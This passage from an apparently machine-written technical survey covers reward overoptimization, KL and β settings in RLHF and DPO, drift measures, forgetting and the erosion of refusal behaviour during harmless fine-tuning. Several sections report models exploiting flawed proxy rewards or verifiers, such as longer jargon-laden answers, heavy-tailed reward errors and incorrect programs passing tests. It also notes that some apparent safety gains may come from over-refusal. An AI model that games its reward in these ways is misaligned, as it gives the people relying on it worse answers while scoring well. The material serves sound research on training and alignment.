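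Overoptimization does not always follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it does no harm. With other proxies, quality can decline from the start. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimization increases.

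*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early decline in a model trained with GRPO to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. On a larger set of 320 questions, the final model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Quality was measured against the correct answers rather than by a learned gold model, so errors in a gold model can't explain the decline.

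The newest revision of these curves relates useful optimization to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because staying close to the reference restricts how strongly a model can favor some answers over others. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. The highest of n normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so a larger dataset raises the second limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only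 37 per cent.

Once K is much larger than log(pM), further divergence cannot raise the limit and only adds to the risk of overoptimization. None of the step-size rules described earlier uses M in this way. On unanimous labels, the distance D that some of these rules are designed to estimate is infinite, while the useful KL divergence in this model is finite.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70B gold model and much smaller proxies. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained policy would follow the same law. The experiment also used no human labels. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards.

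### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. SLiC's loss stops falling on a pair once the pair's margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

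For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference increased. IPO was the least affected. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. When β allowed a large divergence, runs often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate, which agrees with most of Mahadik and colleagues' results.

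Researchers agree less about what to monitor instead. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports 16 DPO settings for an agent that handles airline, retail and banking tasks. One setting reduced the banking score to 0.01. The best sign of a good checkpoint was that the preferred answers were still at least as likely as under the reference model. The margin and accuracy were less informative. But Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and got worse only later. Stopping training as soon as the preferred answers lost probability would have missed that improvement.

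A larger β can hold a model back, even though the rise and fall might suggest that it is the cautious choice. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) shows this in an experiment with online DPO, in which the model writes two new stories for each prompt, a proxy judge picks one, and the model trains on the resulting pair. The gold judge was a 32B model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs.

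They tried five values of β between 0.1 and 0.002. At β = 0.1, the peak gold Elo was 357, at a KL divergence of about 0.06. At β = 0.002, it was 1122, at a divergence of about 0.89. A smaller β did not always do better, since 0.02 slightly beat 0.01, but the gold judge rated the stories from the smallest β highest. Each β defines a different loss, so a user who successfully minimizes one still doesn't know whether another would have given a better model.

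Raychev and colleagues caution that this result does not establish a safe threshold for divergence. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, and the KL figures were smoothed before being saved. A smaller β might also have led to overoptimization in a longer run. In a separate experiment at β = 0.02, with a proxy judge that reasons before it decides, the model's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

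A more accurate proxy judge did not always produce a better model. One that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 per cent of fixed story pairs produced a better model than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent. The gold rating was imperfect too. In one of the highly rated runs, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Readers who want variety would probably rate those stories lower than the gold judge did.

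### When the theorem holds and the model gets worse

A small change to the example |x − 10| shows how the optimizer can succeed when the user does not. Let |x − 10| be the proxy loss and |x − 4| the loss that measures what people want, with x = 0 as the reference model. The proxy is convex and stays fixed, its slope never exceeds 1, its gradients have no noise, and its minimum is at a finite distance, so it satisfies all the theorems' assumptions.

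DoG and well-tuned SGD both end close to x = 10, as the theory predicts. The true loss there is 6, compared with 4 at the start, so training has made the model worse. SGD with a learning rate of 0.0005 only reaches x = 5 in 10,000 steps. Its proxy loss is still 5, which is a badly tuned run by the theorem's standard, but its true loss is only 1. A tuning-free guarantee can therefore hold while the model gets worse, because it only bounds the gap between the proxy loss and its minimum.

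The loss is at fault here, not the optimizer, and a better loss would help everyone. But when the loss is flawed, tuning by hand has an advantage that the theory doesn't cover. Someone who compares finished models by win rate would pick the run that stopped at 5 over the one that reached 10, even without knowing why it was better.

Attia and Koren's search over step sizes could be adapted to this kind of choice by ranking the results by win rate instead of estimated loss. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so 500 independent comparisons estimate it with a standard error of at most about 2.2 percentage points. The search would then identify a good model among the candidates, but it would not guarantee that any candidate was close to the best possible. It would still need several runs, and if a language model judged the comparisons, its judgments would be another proxy.

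## What drift is and which settings limit it

In the example with the proxy loss |x − 10|, the run with the very low learning rate gave the best model because it stayed closer to the reference. Distance is easy to define when a model has one weight. For a language model with billions of weights, "drift" can mean three things:

- Weight drift is the distance ‖w − w₀‖ between the trained weights and the reference model's weights.
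- Output drift is the KL divergence between the two models' answers, averaged over some set of prompts.
- Behavioural drift is a change in the result of a test, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

A model can drift a lot in one of the three senses and hardly at all in another, and most settings affect only one of them.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

Let δ = w − w₀. For small δ, weight drift and output drift are related by

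KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher matrix. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this relation to study how fine-tuning damages safety. To compute F, take an answer that the reference model wrote, find the gradient g of its log-probability with respect to the weights, form the matrix ggᵀ, and average over many answers and prompts. The formula has no term proportional to δ because KL divergence is zero at the reference and never negative, so its slope there is zero.

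F is small along some directions and large along others. A move of length 0.1 along a direction of curvature 0.01 gives a divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.00005 nats. The same move along a direction of curvature 100 gives 0.5 nats, 10,000 times as much.

A model with two weights, a and b, and two possible answers shows where such differences come from. Let the log-odds of the first answer be 20a + 0.2b, and let both weights start at zero, so each answer has a probability of 50 per cent. The curvature is then 100 along a and 0.01 along b. Raising b by 0.1 raises the first answer's probability to 50.5 per cent, whereas raising a by 0.1 raises it to 88 per cent. For the change in a, the formula gives a divergence of 0.5 nats, but the exact value is 0.43 because the formula gets less accurate as the change grows.

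DoG and D-Adaptation would measure both moves as 0.1, and so would Prodigy, which estimates the largest change in any single weight. The distance D that these methods estimate therefore measures weight drift, and it can be the same for a move that nobody would notice and one that changes most of the model's answers.

In large networks, a few directions have very high curvature and most have almost none. If a model with a billion weights has 100 directions of curvature 100 and is flat in all the others, a random move of length 0.1 gives an average divergence of only 0.00000005 nats, because almost none of the move lies along the sensitive directions. But fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier work that found that random changes within a "safety basin" around the trained weights left safety intact, while fine-tuning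 moved the weights out of the basin.

Springer and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning can damage safety because the curvature of the task's loss can bend the weights' path towards directions that matter for safety, even if the first gradients avoid them. Under their conditions, movement along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, and doubling a short run would multiply the minimum damage by 16. The theorem covers only early training and assumes that the starting model is already optimal on the safety skill. Consistent with this explanation, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that safety fell during harmless fine-tuning as the weights drifted further towards particular "danger directions".

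### Equal divergence with unequal behaviour

KL divergence is closer to what users notice, but it averages over prompts and counts every change in wording. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, and training raises the chance that the model complies from 1 to 99 per cent. The divergence on those prompts is 4.5 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.00045. If training instead makes the model start every answer with "Sure", which the reference model did half the time, the average is 0.69 nats. The harmless change therefore adds about 1,500 times as much divergence as the dangerous one.

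The result therefore depends on which prompts go into the average. Springer and colleagues point out that divergence on safety-related prompts is what matters for safety, and it can be very different from divergence on the fine-tuning data.

Drift limits also depend on the length of an answer, because many reinforcement-learning recipes sum a KL penalty over all the tokens (words or word pieces) that the model writes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which the model samples many solutions to a problem and earns a reward when its final answer matches the majority. Changing 500 tokens of reasoning by 1 nat each adds 500 nats to the penalty, but changing a three-token final answer by the same amount per token adds only 3. The model can therefore raise its reward with the smallest penalty by giving the same final answer every time and leaving its reasoning almost unchanged.

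### What each setting limits

| Setting | What it acts on | Does it set a bound? |
|---|---|---|
| β in RLHF | KL divergence on the training prompts | Only if rewards are bounded |
| β in DPO | Margins on the training pairs | Not on unanimous pairs |
| Learning rate and number of steps | Weights | Yes, roughly, with Adam |
| Early stopping | Whatever the stopping rule measures | Yes, if the checks are frequent |
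| Gradient clipping | Length of each SGD step | Yes with SGD, given the learning rate and number of steps |
| PPO's clipping | Change in probabilities since the last batch | Not on the total change |
| Adapter rank | Directions in which each weight matrix can change | Not on distance |
| Choice of reference model | The point from which KL is measured | No |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty alone discourages drift without capping it, but if every reward lies between 0 and R, the model that maximizes the penalized objective has a divergence of at most R/β. That model must score at least as well as the reference, whose divergence is zero, so β times its divergence can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference, which is at most R.

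This cap can be very loose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution, gives a reward of 0 or 1. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes β = 1 as far above the values common in RLVR, such as 0.04. If the penalty applies to the divergence of the whole answer, β = 1 caps that divergence at 1 nat, while β = 0.04 caps it at 25 nats. At 25 nats, an answer that the reference model gives once in 70 billion attempts could become certain.

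The learning rate and the number of steps limit weight drift directly. Adam usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so 1,000 steps at DPO's original default of 0.000001 move no weight by much more than 0.001. This limit is a poor guide to output drift, because the effect of a weight change depends on the curvature. AdamW's weight decay does not keep the weights near the reference, because it pulls them towards zero.

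Clipping long gradients limits the length of SGD's steps. It has less effect with Adam, because Adam's steps don't change when all the gradients are divided by the same number. But it still stops an occasional huge gradient from having a large influence.

PPO's clipping restrains only the changes made on each batch of answers. The next batch starts from the changed model, so the changes can compound. Fifty increases of 20 per cent multiply a probability by about 9,100.

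The rank of a LoRA adapter limits the directions in which each weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) describes LoRA as constraining the size of the update, which is not strictly correct, because LoRA sets no limit on how large the matrices B and A can grow during training. Even a rank-1 adapter could move the model along a very sensitive direction.

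The reference model is usually the model at the start of training, but DPO also works with a different one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tried stronger reference models in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, and these improved results only when they were compatible with the model being trained. Compatibility probably depends on similar architectures or pretraining data. Because β limits divergence from whichever reference is used, a model can stay close to a new reference and still move far from its starting point.

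A developer can also limit behavioural drift directly. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) constrains how often fine-tuning makes the model less safe, instead of adding an average safety loss to the objective. This method produced fewer safety regressions than standard weighted objectives. However, the constraint depends on the chosen safety examples and may miss kinds of harm they do not cover.

### How β and the learning rate interact

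Lowering β does not always let the model move further. At the start of DPO, the slope of the loss with respect to a pair's margin is −β/2, so a smaller β also makes the first gradients smaller. The table shows margins, in nats, for the earlier model with the margin as its only weight, trained by gradient descent on one label:

| β | Learning rate | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
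| 0.1 | 1 | 4.4 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.9 | 218 |

At the same learning rate, the smaller β gives a smaller margin even after 10,000 steps. With a learning rate ten times as high, the run with the smaller β takes as long a first step as the run with β = 0.1, and its margin ends up almost five times as large. With Adam, however, β has little effect on how fast the weights move early in training, because Adam mostly cancels a constant factor in the gradients.

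In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the interaction on a 1.5-billion-weight model that learned mathematics from correct and incorrect solutions. They lowered the learning rate as they raised β, to keep the first steps similar in length. With β = 0.001, accuracy peaked at about 80.9 per cent and then collapsed. The runs with β = 0.01 and 0.1 stayed stable but peaked lower, at 80.3 and 78.3 per cent.

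The learning rate in the most stable run was 0.00000001, a hundredth of the rate in the run that collapsed. The runs used AdamW, so some of the stability may have come from the low learning rate rather than from β. The paper also reports tuning the learning rate separately for the two smaller values of β, and concludes that a high β permits larger steps but often limits the best accuracy a model can reach.

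Liu and colleagues looked for the best β in DPO with two 7B models and a fixed training recipe. These are scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers to instructions, with a correction for length:

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

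The useful range of β was narrow and differed between the two models. The best values were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models, but halving each model's best value lowered its score. Tulu's score fell below what it had been before DPO. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the share of held-out pairs on which Mistral assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one kept rising, from 49.5 per cent to 70.4 per cent. Someone who used that measure to choose β would have picked the worst of the five settings.

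### Forgetting

Training on a new task often damages skills the model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the kind of drift that best predicts this forgetting. They trained a 3B language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO across many settings and measured forgetting on unrelated tasks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO forgot much less, even without a KL penalty.

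Language models were too expensive for a systematic comparison of possible predictors, so they built a smaller experiment. A three-layer network first learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognize pictures of clothing. Further training used only the digits, and forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained for each measure:

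| Measure of drift | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 96% |
| KL divergence, averaged over the new model's outputs | 93% |
| Weight distance, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 58% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

Both KL divergences were measured on the new task, so a developer can compute them without data from every old task. In the language models, the first explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Weight distance predicted forgetting poorly even when weighted by the Fisher matrix, possibly because ½ δᵀFδ approximates KL divergence only for small weight changes. An optimizer's estimate of D would therefore have been a poor predictor of forgetting in this experiment.

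GRPO's advantage came from training on the model's own answers. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, and the reference model gives A 30 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning samples answers and makes the correct ones more likely. If it preserves their proportions, the trained model gives A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.92 nats. Supervised training on examples that all use B produces a model that always answers B, with a divergence of 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward finds the fully correct model that is closest in KL to the starting one.

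Supervised training can cause even less forgetting if its examples keep the divergence low. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy at the smallest divergence. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The researchers don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old skills, and they did not test the largest models.

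### Loss of safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that much of this damage came from the optimizer's settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, changing only the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches averaged before each update and the number of passes through the data. Unsafe answers on their main test fell from 15.96 to 4.62 per cent. The model's instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so it had not become safer simply by learning less.

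The improvement is less impressive on other tests. The first four rows give the percentage of unsafe answers, and the last gives the score on complex but harmless prompts, where higher is better:

| Test | Standard settings | Tuned settings | LoRA | Gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (main test) | 15.96 | 4.62 | 3.72 | 9.62 |
| SafetyInstruct | 8.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 5.66 | 6.37 | 5.66 | 6.32 |
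| WildJailbreak | 57.50 | 48.85 | 44.40 | 50.00 |
| Harmless prompts | 80.48 | 74.76 | 73.33 | 73.33 |

With the tuned settings, the model still gave unsafe answers to almost half of the WildJailbreak prompts, which are written to trick it into complying. All three changes also lowered the score on harmless prompts, so some of the apparent safety may have come from refusing too much.

Across Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned models, unsafe answers became more common as the weights moved further from the original. This fits poorly with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that weight distance predicts little. Weight distance may be more informative when runs use similar training methods, and fail when the methods differ. Kim and colleagues also tested an L2 penalty on changes in the weights. With the Dolly dataset, it lowered unsafe answers on the main test only from 15.96 to 14.42 per cent, and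 with the Alpaca dataset it didn't lower them at all. The penalty treats all directions of weight change alike, so the weights can still move in the directions to which safety is sensitive.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give reasons to doubt any single safety figure. They trained LoRA adapters for four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 safety questions after each pass through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common. By the fifth pass, the two 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, so stopping after one pass could have led to the conclusion that fine-tuning made them less safe.

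Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Conclusions also depended on the choice of benchmark and judge. A limit on behavioural drift would be subject to the same errors, although behaviour is what people care about most.

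### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, uses an objective with clipping but no KL term. *UloRL* (2025) copies this choice for training on very long answers, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets β to zero in most of its work.

These recipes mostly use automatic checks instead of a learned reward model, which weakens one of the original reasons for the penalty. A program that compares an answer with the known solution does not become unreliable when the model's style changes. Learning to reason at length also requires a model to move far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages. The results on forgetting are another argument against the penalty, since reinforcement learning stayed fairly close to the starting model without one.

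*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that with β = 0 the objective does not refer to the starting model, which allows forgetting. A tendency to stay close to the starting model is weaker than a constraint and may not last through a long run. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise warns that a model without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant answers.

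PPO's clipping holds the model near its most recent version, while the KL penalty holds it near the starting model. As training moves these two versions apart, fewer models are close to both, and some good ones become unreachable. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalizing divergence from a blend of the two, so that the reference partly follows the model. On a helpfulness task, a version of PPO with this penalty beat the starting model in 88.4 per cent of comparisons, against 80.9 per cent for standard PPO. It also earned more reward at the same divergence from the starting model. Another language model judged the comparisons, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

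Automatic checks can also accept wrong answers, such as an incorrect program that passes every available test. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a KL penalty cannot guarantee fewer such errors without also losing correct answers. Suppose that in the example with answers A and B, the check accepts both but only A is correct. The penalized optimum multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, and a larger β makes that factor smaller. With β = 1, A rises from 30 to 48 per cent and B from 10 to 16. With β = 0.04, they rise to 75 and 25 per cent. If B were the correct answer instead, the training record would be identical, so no rule that uses only that record could identify which answer to suppress.

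### When a KL limit fails

A KL penalty can fail even in RLHF with a carefully chosen β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty fails depends on how often the error is extremely large.

Suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² among the reference model's answers. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. An error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. If a new model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference, its average reward rises by at least 100, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.002 nats. Average quality hardly changes, since 9,999 answers in 10,000 are unchanged. With even larger errors, the average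 reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

This is not possible when errors are normally distributed. An error above six standard deviations has a probability of about one in a billion. Producing answers with such errors once in 10,000 attempts adds about 0.001 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by only about 0.0006 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best model grows without limit as β approaches zero.

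Their experiments suggest that this failure is not common today. They examined two open reward models, and the rewards looked light-tailed in the most realistic tests. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. A model that produced the best example 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. Training might also never find an extreme answer that occurs once in a trillion attempts. The failure cannot occur with bounded rewards, such as the 0-or-1 rewards of RLVR. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so light tails alone do not make a KL penalty safe.

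*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes measuring drift with the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference model's answers. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a very rare answer far more likely adds little to it. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, the new model's chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, while its KL divergence is 0.002 nats, so even a small chi-squared penalty would discourage the change.

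The paper's guarantee for this approach depends on how well the preference data cover the answers a good model would give. The β that gives the tightest bound also depends on this coverage, which a developer usually cannot know before training.

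## Methods that set the drift limit automatically

Since nobody knows the best β before training, several methods adjust it during training, calculate it from the data, or do without it. Some of these methods keep the model at a drift limit that a person chose, some choose the limit from training signals such as the model's margins, and some set no explicit limit on how far the model can end up from its starting point.

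### Steering β towards a KL target

The oldest of these methods comes from an early paper on RLHF for language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. They therefore wrote a controller that changes β until the divergence reaches a target. At each update it calculates the relative error

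e = (KL − target) / target

It cuts e off at −0.2 or 0.2 if the value lies outside that range, then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β starts at 0.1, and the divergence rises from 3 to 9 nats over three updates:

| Update | Measured KL | Relative error | After the cut-off | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1000 × 0.98 = 0.0980 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0980 × 1.01 = 0.0990 |
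| 3 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0990 × 1.02 = 0.1010 |

By the third update the divergence is 50 per cent above the target, but β is only 1 per cent above its starting value. The cut-off allows a change of at most 2 per cent per update, so doubling β takes about 35 updates.

The first update lowers β because the divergence is below the target. The controller therefore weakens the penalty below the target as well as strengthening it above. As long as moving further earns more reward, it lets the model go to about 6 nats, even if 3 nats would have been good enough.

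A KL target does have an advantage over a fixed β, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the original model's answers. If those rewards were normally distributed, the best model for a given β would have a divergence of 1/(2β²) from the original, so a divergence of 6 nats would require β = 0.29. If the standard deviation of the rewards were doubled, the same divergence would require β = 0.58. The controller would adjust β to the right value automatically in both cases.

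A person still has to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues chose 6 nats for a model that continued stories with vivid descriptions and 10 nats for one that continued them cheerfully. They treated the penalty as part of the task, because the human labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Labellers preferred the trained models' continuations to the original model's 86 per cent of the time for description and 88 per cent for cheerfulness. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't include a comparison between the controller and a fixed β.

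A controller can also perform badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. Partway through, the reward began to fall because the model had moved so far from the original that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but diverged much further from the original model.

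### Constraints with Lagrange multipliers

The controller resembles a standard technique for constrained optimization. To maximize reward while keeping the divergence at or below 6 nats, we can subtract β(KL − 6) from the reward, where β is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. We raise β when the divergence is above 6 and lower it, though never below zero, when the divergence is below 6. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that β in the 2019 controller changes as such a multiplier would.

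Their own method constrains the rewards instead. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They first trained without a KL penalty to find the level of each reward beyond which a separate evaluation score began to fall. Then they trained a new model to stay as close as possible to the original while bringing each reward to that level. The multipliers on the rewards ranged from −1 to 1, so a reward that overshot its level could get a negative weight.

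This version scored higher than PPO with tuned fixed weights and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. But when Moskovitz and colleagues set the levels 10 per cent lower, the score levelled off too early, and when they set them 10 per cent higher, the model overoptimized. Finding good levels took ten runs, the same number they used to tune PPO. Another version searched for the levels within a single, longer run by periodically checking the evaluation score. This also automates the choice of limit, but it needs a measure of true quality. The evaluation score here combined automatic measures of text overlap and variety, which the researchers chose for their ability to show overoptimization rather than for their agreement with human judgment.

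Multipliers can react slowly too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model. The smooth function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 slowed them down, so they stayed high too long after the model met its constraint. Clipping them at −1 and 1 worked better.

Other constrained methods keep β fixed. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual approach, which gives each constrained reward its own multiplier and includes a fixed KL penalty. The developer therefore has to choose a value of β as well as a required level for each reward.

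*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies this idea to safety. Its method maximizes a learned safety score while keeping a learned helpfulness score above a floor of −0.647. In an experiment with two candidate answers per prompt, the starting policy's helpfulness was −0.887, below the floor. Training raised it to −0.648 and raised the safety score from −1.90 to −1.60. On 7,000 test examples, the trained policy's helpfulness was slightly above the floor.

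The search for the multiplier in that paper is a convex problem, even though training a language model is not. Let λ be the multiplier on helpfulness. If the policy is always the exact optimum for the current λ, the function to minimize over λ has the slope

average helpfulness − floor

and its curvature is proportional to the variance of helpfulness, which can't be negative. The slope is bounded if the rewards are, and the minimum lies at a finite λ if some policy can beat the floor. A parameter-free method could therefore set λ with its full convex guarantee. With only two candidate answers, computing the exact optimum is easy. A neural network is never exactly optimal for the current λ, so there the guarantee no longer applies.

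### Setting β from the model's margins

The methods so far need a person to set a limit. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts β for every batch of preference pairs. The researchers had found that the best β depended on the data. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42 to 33 per cent when the two answers in a pair were close in quality, but a higher β helped when one answer was clearly worse.

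Let M be the average DPO margin in a batch multiplied by a baseline β₀, usually 0.1, and let M₀ be a running average of M over earlier batches. The method sets

β = β₀ (1 + α(M − M₀))

With α = 0.5, a batch whose M is 0.4 above the running average gets a β of 0.12. The method also drops 20 per cent of the pairs in each batch. Pairs with unusual margins are more likely to be dropped, since they may be mislabelled or the model may have little left to learn from them.

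β-DPO requires a person to choose β₀, α, the share of pairs to keep and how fast the running average M₀ updates. Because M₀ follows M, batches above and below it roughly cancel out, and β averages close to β₀ over the run. β-DPO therefore adjusts the drift limit from batch to batch, but a person still sets its overall level through β₀.

On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred a 2.8B model's answers to the dataset's own preferred answers 57.1 per cent of the time after β-DPO and 51.5 per cent after DPO. Changing β without dropping pairs gave 55.2 per cent. For a 410M model, the rate was 30.2 per cent after β-DPO and 26.2 per cent after DPO. Changing β alone gave only 27.2 per cent, so most of the smaller model's gain came from dropping pairs.

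Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for each pair, which did worse than either plain DPO or a β per batch. On a mixture in which 40 per cent of the pairs had one clearly worse answer, the win rate was 29.2 per cent for plain DPO, 34.9 per cent with a β per batch and 16.8 per cent with a β per pair. Individual margins varied so much that some pairs got extreme values of β.

### Testing a slightly different β

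ε-DPO does set β for each pair, but it uses a different signal. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how the model would treat a pair if they had trained it with a slightly different β. Training extra models would be far too expensive, so they extrapolate from the two models DPO already uses. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next word. To imitate a model trained with the lower value β/(1 + ε), they use

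(1 + ε) × the current model's logits − ε × the reference model's logits

To imitate the higher value β/(1 − ε), the method swaps the signs of both ε terms. A pair gets the lower β if the lower β separates the preferred answer from the rejected one more clearly than the current β does, and the higher β separates them less clearly. It gets the higher β if the pattern is reversed, and otherwise keeps the current β. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next batch.

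For one-word answers, the normalizing constants in this test cancel, and the extrapolation changes the log-ratio of the two answers by ε times the DPO margin. The pair therefore gets a lower β whenever its margin is positive, meaning that the model has already moved in the direction of the label. Longer answers can behave differently, because the model normalizes again at every word.

Nothing in the rule pulls β back to its initial value. Suppose β starts at 0.1, ε is 0.1, and in every batch 60 per cent of pairs get the lower value, 20 per cent get the higher one and 20 per cent get no change. β is 0.097 after one batch and below 0.004 after 100. The user chooses the initial β and ε, but the final β also depends on the data and the length of the run.

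Llama-3-8B-Instruct's reported length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.4 per cent after ε-DPO, 43.4 after β-DPO and 40.3 after DPO, although the scores for the other methods come from earlier papers. A larger ε made both the score and the divergence from the reference model rise faster.

### Asking a language model about each pair

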